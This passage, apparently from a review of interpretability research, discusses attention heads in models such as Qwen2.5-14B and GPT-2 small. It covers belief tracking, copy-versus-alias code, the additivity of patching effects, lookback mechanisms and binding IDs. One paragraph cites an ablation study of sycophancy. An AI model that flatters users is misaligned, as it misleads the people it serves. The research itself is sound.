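They also wrote versions without beliefs, in which a photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. A third set of prompts uses short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, b keeps its old contents when the program later changes a. After `b = a`, b is an alias, another name for the same list, so it changes too. In all three tasks, a belief, photograph or variable either still reflects an earlier state or is up to date. Sahin and colleagues call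 the first case divergence.

For each task, they made one set of prompt pairs that changes divergence but keeps the answer, and another that changes the answer but keeps divergence. They also made a third set that changes both, and its effects were close to the sum of the effects from the other two. They patched each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at the final position, using 129 to 198 pairs for each combination of story, condition and direction. A condition's fingerprint is the list of average scores for all the heads in that condition.

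In the belief task, divergence heads cluster mainly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and answer heads mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two fingerprints correlate at only 0.21, or 0.26 with negative scores set to zero. The two sets of heads share five members in the belief task and one in each of the photograph and code tasks.

Comparing the same condition across tasks gives much higher correlations:

| Tasks compared | Divergence fingerprints | Answer fingerprints |
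|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Largely the same heads therefore respond to whether Alice missed the move and to whether a Python list is a copy. The answer heads are also similar across tasks. One control story has no character or photograph, and the model only has to say where something is now. Its answer fingerprint correlated 0.91 with the one for beliefs, so these answer heads are unlikely to be specialised for beliefs.

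A fingerprint shows which heads matter, but the same heads could produce different outputs in two tasks. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 divergence heads from the belief task and computed the average difference in each head's output between prompts with and without divergence, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs on other prompts, scaling each one to the size of that head's usual difference in the task under test.

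On belief prompts, the signals from photographs shifted the logit difference towards the other location by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the signals from beliefs and 15.6 for those from code. These figures are relative to random changes of the same size. Reversing the signals reversed the effect, while shuffling them among the heads reduced it to less than one logit. So the effect seems to depend on each head receiving its own signal.

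The transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph prompts, signals from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own signals, and signals from code had 23%. On code prompts, signals from beliefs had 36% of the effect of code's own signals, and signals from photographs had 39%. Beliefs and code have the most similar divergence fingerprints, but their signals are only partly interchangeable. This suggests that the tasks share many heads but only some of what those heads write.

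The basic pattern also appeared in Gemma-2-27B. The answer heads for beliefs were in later layers than the divergence heads, and the two fingerprints had a correlation of 0.25 with negative scores set to zero. The divergence heads for beliefs and photographs overlapped. Sahin and colleagues ran the steering experiments only in Qwen.

### Comparing what the heads represent

Patching shows that a head's output affects the answer, but not what information the output contains. To learn what it contains, both groups of researchers compared a head's outputs across many prompts using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

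An example set has four Python programs: a copy and an alias whose answer is "R", and a copy and an alias whose answer is "S". If a head represents divergence, its outputs should be similar for the two copies and similar for the two aliases. If it represents the answer, its outputs should be similar for programs that share an answer. Researchers measure how different the head's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then compare the resulting table with idealised ones, such as a table with 0 for every pair that shares an answer and 1 for every pair that doesn't. They use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the differences rank.

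On the ABA and ABB task, the outputs of both the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly reflected the words' roles, but also retained some information about the words themselves. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to use these outputs to identify which rule a prompt followed. It was over 98% accurate on prompts made of entirely different words from those in training, so the outputs contain a general signal for the rule. In the retrieval heads, the queries mainly represented the role, the values mainly the word, and the keys a mixture of both.

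In Sahin and colleagues' stories, a false belief always matches the option mentioned first, such as Elm Avenue, and a true belief always matches the second. A head that represents "she missed it" would therefore look almost the same as one that represents "the first place". To separate these two possibilities, they used 144 Python programs in which the position of the queried element varies independently of whether the list is a copy or an alias.

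| Heads (number) | Correlation with copy/alias status | Correlation with answer identity |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence heads found with code (12) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Divergence heads found with stories (32) | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Answer heads found with code (14) | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Answer heads found with stories (22) | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The first three rows fit the expected division of labour. None of the three position measures correlated above 0.30 with the outputs of either set of divergence heads. The last row fits less well, because the answer heads found with stories correlate more with copy/alias status than with the answer.

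Sahin and colleagues caution against comparing those two numbers directly. Each idealised table contains only zeros and ones, while the measured differences nearly all have distinct values, so even a perfect match cannot reach a correlation of 1. If a share p of the pairs count as the same, the highest possible value is about

√(3p(1 − p))

The maximum is 0.87 when half of the pairs match, as they do for copy/alias status in this experiment. It would be 0.52 if one pair in ten matched. The 0.85 in the first row is therefore close to the maximum, and the values for answer identity may be closer to their own maximum than they look.

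The overlap between the head sets may also contribute. For the steering experiment, Sahin and colleagues took the top 32 divergence heads for beliefs and removed any that were also among the top 22 answer heads. That left 22 divergence heads, so ten were on both lists. If these are the same lists as in the table, as their sizes and descriptions suggest, nearly half of the answer heads in the last row are also divergence heads.

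A second experiment gave a clearer result. Each program now contained both a copy and an alias, and the question could be about either one. The answer heads identified using stories correlated 0.42 with answer identity and only 0.11 with copy/alias status. So in the first experiment, these heads may have responded partly to how the programs were written.

In the second experiment, the divergence heads' outputs reflected whether the list as a whole was a separate copy, but carried almost no further signal about whether the queried element differed. A separate copy can still match the original at that element, as when a program changes only the first element and the query is about the second. In the marble story, the heads' behavior would be like registering that Sally missed something, whether or not it was the marble.

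But the divergence heads' correlation with copy/alias status was much lower this time, at 0.29 and 0.23. They correlated more with the position of the queried element, at 0.41 and 0.50. Sahin and colleagues therefore patched again, using pairs of programs with the correct answer at the same position. The heads' effects were between 89% and 99% of those in unmatched pairs. These heads can therefore influence the answer without a difference in position, although their outputs may still carry information about position.

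### How separate are the two groups?

Yang and colleagues say their two conditions allow a "double dissociation". The term comes from the study of brain damage, where one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another shows the reverse. For attention heads, a strict double dissociation would mean that rule or divergence heads have no effect when only the answer changes, and that retrieval heads have no effect when only the rule or divergence changes.

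The results for beliefs are less clean. The lists of 32 and 22 heads in the steering experiment shared ten heads, while random lists of those sizes drawn from 1,920 heads would share fewer than one on average. The overlap of five heads is also well above chance. A correlation of 0.21 is consistent with that overlap, because most heads in both fingerprints score near zero. If each fingerprint had 25 heads with equal scores and zeros everywhere else, sharing five of those heads would produce a correlation of about 0.19.

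Some heads also score high on both tests. Wessel found that head 31 of layer 24 in Qwen 3-4B was the top retrieval head when the prompt contained ten examples and also the third-ranked symbolic induction head. Its retrieval score was about four times its induction score, so it isn't equally involved in both, but assigning it to only one group would miss its role in the other.

In some models, symbolic induction heads seem to carry something specific to the words along with the rule. Wessel patched these heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with a single example, using either the same words in both prompts or different ones. Using different words made almost no difference in Llama 3.1-8B, but it reduced the improvement on ABA to 69% of its usual size in Gemma and 52% in Qwen.

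Ablation cannot provide the missing half of the dissociation on a task like this. If the model needs the rule to find the word, removing either group of heads will lead to a wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues observed. Separating the groups by ablation would require a task that depends on only one of them.

Upstream heads can influence retrieval heads only if they are in earlier layers, but their position alone doesn't show that they do. Sahin and colleagues provide more direct evidence in another experiment, where altering the divergence signal redirected the answer heads' attention.

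The two groups are mostly different heads, with a modest overlap and clearly different average effects. This is enough to reject the idea that one set of heads does everything, but it doesn't support a sharp boundary between the groups. The number of shared heads depends on where the researchers cut off each list.

### Heads that represent a concept and heads that drive the answer

The groups of heads discussed so far were all selected by their effect on the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether a search for heads that represent a concept would find the same ones. They used seven relations, such as opposites and causes, and presented each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ranked the heads in four Llama and Qwen models twice, using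 patching to find the heads that produce function vectors and similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the second group's outputs a concept vector.

The two kinds of heads lie in similar layers but are mostly different heads. Depending on the model, the top 20 of each kind had 0 to 4 heads in common, and the top 100 had 6 to 39.

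Opiełka and colleagues tested each vector on a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation. Adding the function vector for opposites taken from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. But the function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with one. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

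In general, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors worked more consistently across formats. But concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a concept that is already present but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept heads normally pass information to the function-vector heads or are a backup that the model rarely uses.

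This seems to conflict with the transfer from photographs and code to beliefs, since Sahin and colleagues also selected heads by their causal effect. The difference may come from how the two groups computed their signals. A function vector is an average output, so it includes whatever the prompts in one format have in common. Sahin and colleagues subtracted one average from another within the same task, which cancels much of what is specific to the format. The heads that drive the answer may therefore carry a fairly general signal mixed with a lot of information about format.

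Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, measured how much each kind of head matters by removing heads from 17 models. They mainly wanted to compare heads with recordings of human brain activity, but they also ranked heads by concept representation and by causal effect. The models had to complete sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". For each ranking, the researchers compared removing the selected heads with removing the same number of random heads.

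Removing the function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the largest difference at 12.5% of all heads removed. For concept heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points, at 19.5% of heads removed. Concept heads therefore also contribute to the answer, but considerably less. Part of each difference could be due to the heads' positions in the model, because the random heads did not come from the same layers.

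In another test, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 Llama-3.1-70B heads that attend to repeated words. Many of these heads lie before or among the concept heads. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern on every trial from the outputs of the remaining late concept heads. The model still represented the pattern but used it less successfully.

A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to its importance for retrieval. Some heads attend mainly to the word that appears only once, such as "risk", and that word is the correct answer in five of the study's eight patterns. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best matched this pattern of attention, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

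## Do the effects of the two groups add up?

Sahin and colleagues say that the divergence heads and the answer heads are mostly different, and that the two groups combine "compositionally" to produce the answer. Their main evidence for the second claim is a test of whether the effects of changing divergence alone and changing the answer alone add up to the effects of changing both.

### The prediction

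For the marble story, a pair of prompts that changes both properties could use the same move, from the basket to the box. In the source version Sally misses it, so the answer is "basket". In the target version she watches, so the answer is "box". Patching in a head that signals "she missed it" should turn the second answer into "basket", where the marble started. Patching in a head that writes "basket" should do the same. Both kinds of head push towards the same word, so if each head keeps the effect it had when only one property changed, then

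x_dual ≈ x_div + x_ans

Each x is one condition's fingerprint, with one score per head. An invented example with three heads shows how the comparison works.

| Head | Only divergence changes | Only the answer changes | Sum | Both change, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

The last column has a correlation of about 0.93 with the sum, but only 0.31 with the divergence column and 0.29 with the answer column. Adding 1,917 heads that do nothing would raise these figures to 0.99, 0.73 and 0.71, because those heads would score zero in every column. Most heads in a real model score near zero, so a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 with one part alone is unremarkable, and the important measure is how much higher the correlation with the sum is.

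### The measured fingerprints

Across the 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the sum did much better than either part on the belief stories.

| Compared with the fingerprint when both change | All scores | Negative scores set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence fingerprint | 0.807 | 0.834 |
| Answer fingerprint | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Sum of the two | 0.980 | 0.971 |

In Gemma-2-27B, with 1,472 heads, the sum reached 0.986.

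A correlation ignores scale, so it would still be perfect if every measured effect were half the predicted one. Sahin and colleagues therefore also fitted

x_dual = a · x_div + b · x_ans + c

where exact addition means that a and b are 1 and c is 0.

| Model and task | a (divergence) | b (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, beliefs | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Gemma, beliefs | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, code | 1.03 | 1.01 |

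On Qwen's belief stories, the answer effects are about a fifth smaller when divergence also changes. This barely affects the correlation. The published correlations imply that even the best weighted sum would reach only about 0.984, compared with 0.980 for the plain sum.

Heads in the same layer may have similar effects, so the match could reflect which layers matter rather than which heads. To check, Sahin and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer of the summed fingerprint 5,000 times. With negative scores set to zero, the highest correlation from any shuffle was 0.451, compared with 0.971 for the real order, so the match depends on individual heads.

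When the two groups' effects are added, errors tend to be larger for heads with larger predicted effects, with a correlation of 0.69 in Qwen and 0.58 in Gemma. Part of the correlation in Qwen follows from the weight of 0.79, because a shortfall of about a fifth is a larger error when the effect is larger.

The sum's correlation is 0.173 higher than that of the better single part (95% interval 0.077 to 0.220). Sahin and colleagues computed this interval, and those around the fitted weights, by resampling heads rather than prompts. The intervals therefore indicate how much the results depend on which heads are included, but not how much they would vary with new prompts, and all the belief prompts come from three story templates.

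### One head at a time

Each score comes from patching one head alone, so the sum adds the same head's scores from two conditions. It never adds a divergence head's effect to an answer head's effect.

This limits what the test can say about how the groups work together. The argument that follows is an analysis of the test's logic, not a result that Sahin and colleagues report. Take the toy retrieval head from the marble story, and suppose that one upstream head sets its query. If Sally missed the move, the query selects the place where the marble started, and if she watched, it selects the place where the marble ended up. The upstream head influences the answer only through the retrieval head, so this is serial composition in its purest form. Patching each head alone gives these shifts in the logit difference:

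| Head patched | Only divergence changes | Only the answer changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream head | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval head | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

A zero means that the head's output is the same in both prompts. The first two columns add up exactly to the third, so a fully serial mechanism gets a perfect score on the additive test.

Suppose instead that the upstream head feeds a late MLP and has no influence on the retrieval head, which gets its query from somewhere else. The MLP raises the logit of one location by itself. If its contribution is as large as the retrieval head's, all six numbers are the same as before, so the fingerprints cannot show whether one group steers the other or the two act by separate routes.

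A head that mattered only when both properties changed would score zero in the first two columns and high in the third. Many such heads would make the match poor, so the close match suggests that they have little effect here. Most of the influential heads seem to carry one property, or to carry both in a way that lets their effects add.

Rough additivity is also less surprising for single heads than it sounds, because one head makes a small contribution to a large sum. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved a bound on how far the effects of two changes can depart from addition when one is to a component and the other is to everything that bypasses it:

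|interaction| ≤ (size of one change) × (size of the other) × (maximum curvature)

Curvature here measures how far the rest of the network's response is from linear. A similar argument should apply to two changes in a single head's output. If so, the effects of the two changes should add up well for heads with small effects and with larger errors for heads with large ones, which is the pattern in Qwen and Gemma.

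### Patching both groups at once

Testing whether one group feeds the other requires patching them together. A factorial design does this with four runs on the same target prompt: patch neither group, only the upstream heads, only the answer heads, or both. If m is the logit difference in favour of the predicted answer, then

interaction = m_both − m_upstream − m_answer + m_neither

The interaction is zero if the joint effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. Sahin and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the two toy mechanisms show what it could reveal.

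| Shift from patching | Serial, both properties change | Separate routes, both change | Serial, only divergence changes | Separate routes, only divergence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream head | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval head | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads | 7.6 | 15.2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Interaction | −7.6 | 0 | −7.6 | 0 |

In the serial model, patching the retrieval head's output overwrites what the upstream patch would have changed, so applying both patches has the same effect as applying just one, even though each works alone. With separate routes, neither patch interferes with the other.

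The pairs that change only divergence give the cleaner test. When both properties change, the joint effect might be smaller than the sum of the separate effects simply because the logit difference is near its limit. But when only divergence changes, patching the answer heads has no effect by itself, so if it blocks the effect of the upstream patch, that effect must have been passing through the answer heads.

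Real models will probably fall somewhere in between. If patching the answer heads removes 60% of the upstream effect, roughly 60% of that effect depends on those heads and the rest takes other routes. If patching both groups together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, that would suggest the groups are partly redundant, so that when only one is patched, the other still supports the old answer. A joint effect equal to the sum would favour separate routes, although opposite interactions in different heads or prompts could also cancel out and give the same result.

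The experimenters would have to leave out the ten heads that are on both the divergence and answer lists, or treat them as a third group, because a head cannot be patched separately for each role. They would also have to measure each group's effect by patching the whole group together, not by adding up its single-head scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a joint patch includes interactions among every subset of the patched heads, and that single-head scores include none of these interactions.

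The closest test in Sahin and colleagues' data is a steering experiment in which they altered the divergence signal and the answer heads' queries, separately and together. Their averages imply an interaction of about −1.3 logits on false-belief stories and +1.4 on true-belief stories. The effects of the query change and the rest of the edit therefore do not simply add, and they depart from addition in opposite directions for the two kinds of story.

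### What joint interventions have found

The best evidence on interactions comes from GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew how the heads connect. On the names task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced pairs of heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which no name repeats. They tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that supply it with information. In every case, replacing both heads did less damage than the two separate effects added together. Replacing head 8.6 alone lowered the logit difference by 1.21, and replacing induction head 5.5 alone lowered it by 1.08. Replacing both lowered it by about 1.79 instead of 2.30. Serial composition predicts this pattern, but the effects still partly add up, as one would expect when each head also has other inputs or outputs.

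The sign of an interaction can be misleading. The S-inhibition heads also influence the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, and all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions. Removing head 8.6, for example, halves the harm done by negative head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Head 10.7's effect still shrinks, but the interaction is positive because that effect is harmful.

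The sign also depends on whether the experimenter removes heads or adds them. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of ten heads from the same circuit contributes when added to different combinations of the others. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads were the most synergistic pairing, achieving more together than separately. This agrees with the shortfall above, because if two heads depend on each other, adding only one achieves little, while removing only one does most of the damage that removing both would do.

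Backups have the opposite effect when components are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating the name movers together with their backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder case among the early MLPs that help GPT-2 small complete a range of years with a later year. Ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Earlier work had described most of these MLPs as a chain, which should have made the joint effect smaller than the sum.

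Researchers do not always interpret a shortfall in the same way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP units in medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper describes as redundancy. The GPT-2 results suggest that the heads and MLP units might instead depend on each other in series. The four runs alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right, and the study did not replicate the measurement.

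Heads can interact without being connected. *ProxySPEX* (2025) pruned heads in Llama-3.1-8B on history questions and found that interactions became more important in deeper layers, especially among heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, so their effects must interact further on, for example where later layers rescale or transform the sum of their outputs.

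Studies of larger groups have mixed results. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model repeat an irrelevant word from the prompt, such as "Tokyo" when the question is about China's capital. They ablated different combinations of groups of these heads and fitted a regression to the results. Adding interaction terms raised the variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%, so the groups' effects were close to additive. However, these groups differ in how many kinds of relation they serve, rather than in whether they select or retrieve. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) patched "reader" and "writer" heads together in models that complete computer code. The joint effect was between 1.00 and 1.53 times the sum of the single-head effects.

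Whether effects add can also depend on the prompt and on the measure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, ablated ten heads together and found an effect 0.96 times the sum of their individual effects on one type of prompt, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum on two others. The study interprets the excess as a sign that the heads depend on each other. But it measured effects with KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions and grows roughly with the square of a small change. Two small, equal, independent changes in the same direction would therefore produce about twice the sum of their separate divergences.

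In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections in GPT-2 small into three types of gate. An AND gate stops working if any input is removed, an OR gate works until all its inputs are removed, and an ADDER gate receives a separate contribution from each input. On the names task, ADDER gates tended to combine a function from early layers with one from later layers, while AND gates combined different functions that were all necessary. The effects of an early group and a late group can therefore add up at one point in the network and depend on each other at another.

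## What tells retrieval heads where to look

If an earlier signal steers the retrieval heads, changing that signal should change where they attend. Several groups have tested this by altering the signal and tracking the effect on retrieval, because single-head fingerprints cannot test it.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such a signal might be. The experiments, mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used short stories about two people in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

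### Addresses and pointers

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, is stored with information the model may need later, called the payload. The copy at the later token, where the model will need the payload, is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key at the earlier token from the address. The query and key match because both copies come from the same source, so the head attends to the earlier token and its OV circuit copies the payload to the later one. The two copies need not be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices transform them into vectors with a high dot product.

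In the restaurant stories, the reference information is an ordering ID, which marks a character, a container or a drink as the first or second of its kind. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer with two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the address at "coffee" consists of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the drink's own ordering ID. The question brings another copy of Carla's and the cup's IDs to the final position. This pointer matches the address, and the head fetches "second drink".
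2. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the ordering ID stored at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

The first lookback's payload is the second one's pointer, so this is serial composition.

### Testing the links

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final position with its value from another story. The original story's answer was "coffee", its second drink. The other story put Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", its first drink. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

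Like "Cusco" in the request-patching experiments, "beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the patched state must have carried something like "first drink", which the later layers looked up in the original story. The lookup seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed the addresses by replacing the states at the two drinks with states from a version of the story that had the same two sentences in the opposite order. Each drink kept its word but received the other's ordering information. The model then named the wrong drink, most reliably when they replaced the states in layers 33 to 38.

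They also swapped the ordering IDs at their source, which is the names of the characters and containers. The swap changed the answer when they held the states at the drinks fixed, but not when they let those states recompute. In the second case, the address and the pointer change together, so they still match.

The same logic explains a result from stories that state whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between stories in which Bob could and could not see Carla's actions. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, the answer changed only when they patched both places together. If one place holds an address and the other a pointer, patching only one produces a mismatch. It is less clear what this third lookback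 fetches, but Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the observed character's ordering ID.

The experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Qwen also used the two basic lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, though none of the three models could consistently solve stories of that size when they included visibility sentences. On BigToM, a set of more natural stories, the pointer and payload appeared in Llama-3-70B at nearly the same layers as before. But the directions that held the pointer were quite different, so the model seems to use the same procedure but encode the pointer differently.

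### Steering the belief signal

Those experiments mostly infer where the heads attend from the answers that the model gives. Sahin and colleagues measured attention directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 26 answer heads in layers 42 to 46. They took the residual stream at the final position just after layer 41 and averaged it separately over false-belief and true-belief prompts. The difference between the averages is a single direction:

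d = (average state, false belief) − (average state, true belief)

They computed d from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, 225 of each kind. On false-belief prompts they subtracted 4d from the state before it entered layer 42, and on true-belief prompts they added 4d. They did not edit the answer heads themselves.

Before the edit, the heads attended more to the correct location. On false-belief prompts, they gave the old location 11.5% of their attention and the current one 3.5%. On true-belief prompts, they gave the current location 12.0% and the old one 6.8%. In both cases, the edit reversed which location received more attention.

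Sahin and colleagues then tested whether this shift in attention affected the answer. In the restoration test, they kept the edit but reset the 26 heads' queries to their original values. In the transplantation test, they inserted the queries from an edited run into an otherwise normal run. The table shows the average changes in the logit difference in favour of the wrong location.

| Measurement | False belief, direction subtracted | True belief, direction added |
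|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the edit | 13.49 | 5.37 |
| Part reversed by restoring the answer heads' queries | 2.80 (20.8%) | 3.11 (58.0%) |
| Part reversed by restoring other heads' queries | 0.71 (5.2%) | 0.36 (6.7%) |
| Shift caused by transplanting the queries alone | 4.07 (30.1%) | 1.75 (32.6%) |

The third row averages three random sets of 26 heads from the same layers. Restoring the answer heads' queries reversed much more of the shift than restoring the random heads' queries, so the answer heads' queries are one route by which the signal affects the answer. There are other routes, and on false-belief prompts most of the effect remained after restoration. Some of the remaining effect may pass through other heads or MLPs, or act directly on the logits. The tests also replaced whole queries, which affect attention to every token, so they do not isolate the effect of attending to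 one location over the other.

### Attention changed more than the answers

Although the heads' average preference reversed, the model usually gave the same answer as before. After the edit, it chose the other location on only 5.3% of false-belief prompts and 31.1% of true-belief prompts. Sahin and colleagues compared the edit with three control directions of the same length: a random direction, the difference between the averages after shuffling the true and false labels, and a direction built from the outputs of 30 heads outside the selected group.

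| Direction | Accuracy on false belief, direction subtracted | Accuracy on true belief, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| False minus true | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Random | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 92.0% | 78.2% |
| Other heads | 93.3% | 97.8% |

On false-belief prompts, the edit lowered accuracy by about as much as the controls did, and shuffled labels lowered it slightly more than the edit did. On true-belief prompts, the edit lowered accuracy by 28.5 percentage points, about twice as much as shuffled labels did. The evidence that this direction changes the model's choice therefore comes almost entirely from the true-belief prompts.

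Most answers stayed the same despite a shift of 13.49 logits, so the correct location usually led by more than that. One possible reason is that the edit comes late. The answer heads for the belief task start at about layer 36, so some of them may have written the location into the residual stream before layer 42.

The edit is also much stronger than the natural signal. Sahin and colleagues tried several strengths on the test prompts and chose four times the average difference, which produced the most switches to the other location on true-belief prompts. At six times, 58.7% of the responses to those prompts named neither location. Even at the chosen strength, adding the direction to simple location questions that involve no beliefs lowered the average probability of the right word from 0.90 to 0.63. The same caution applies here as to Wessel's amplified function vectors.

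### Role, position or bias

Even where the edit works as intended, the direction has at least three possible interpretations. It could be a pointer to a role, such as "the place Sally last saw the marble". It could be a position code, such as "the first place mentioned", which would resemble the main signal from the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Or it could be a bias that makes the retrieval heads attend more to one of two candidates, without the information needed to pick an item from a longer list.

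With two candidates, a pointer to the outdated location, a code for the first place mentioned, and a bias against the current location can all produce the same result. If Sally watches the marble move from the basket to the box and the experimenter adds the false-minus-true direction, all three select the basket.

A third location would separate them. Suppose that Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally watches, then moves it to a cupboard after Sally leaves. The question is where Anne will look, so the right answer is "cupboard". The three interpretations now predict different effects from adding the direction:

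| What the direction carries | Where attention should go |
|---|---|
| A pointer to the last place Sally saw the marble | Box |
| A code for the first place mentioned | Basket |
| A bias against the marble's current place | Basket and box, with no preference |

This experiment is hypothetical, but Sahin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for tests with three or more candidates, or with several characters whose beliefs differ. They favour an abstract pointer, partly because their Python experiments separated position from divergence. But those experiments examined the divergence heads' outputs on code. The steering direction comes from stories in which the false-belief answer is always the first place mentioned, so it may also encode position.

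### Binding IDs

Some studies of simpler lookup tasks have separated these possibilities further. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B prompts saying, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's, then asked for one person's city. To answer, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. They propose that it gives Alice and France one tag, called a binding ID, and Bob and Thailand another, then finds the country whose tag matches that of the person in the question.

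In their account, the model adds the tag to the representation of the word:

state at "France" = f(France) + b(0)

state at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(1)

If so, averaging each country's state over many prompts with different countries, then subtracting the first country's average from the second's, cancels the countries and leaves b(1) − b(0). Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the countries' tags. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 0 and 3%, and the model now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect, with accuracy of 0 to 1%. Swapping both pairs brought accuracy back to 97% or more, because the tags matched again. Random vectors had almost no effect.

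They also tested whether the model was just using the words' locations in the prompt. LLaMA's attention heads receive information about token positions separately from the residual stream, so they could change a stored state's position without recomputing the state. Swapping the positions of Alice and Bob made almost no difference, and swapping the countries' positions made only a small one. This rules out a lookup based on token location alone. But the model created the tags while processing the two sentences in order, so the tags could still mean "first" and "second".

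Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, though one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

### Twenty candidates

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that order alone is not enough. Their basic design uses two prompts, each of which lists who loves what and then asks what one person loves:

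- Original: Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea. The question is about Tim.
- Source of the patch: Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea. The question is about Ann.

Researchers copied the final-position state from the model's run on the source prompt into its run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the word. The model's answer then shows what information the state carried.

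| Mechanism | What the state carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

With 20 groups of words in Gemma-2-2B, the positional signal determined almost all the answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one indicated, so the positional signal seems to become blurred there. The lexical and reflexive signals are sharper and compensate for this.

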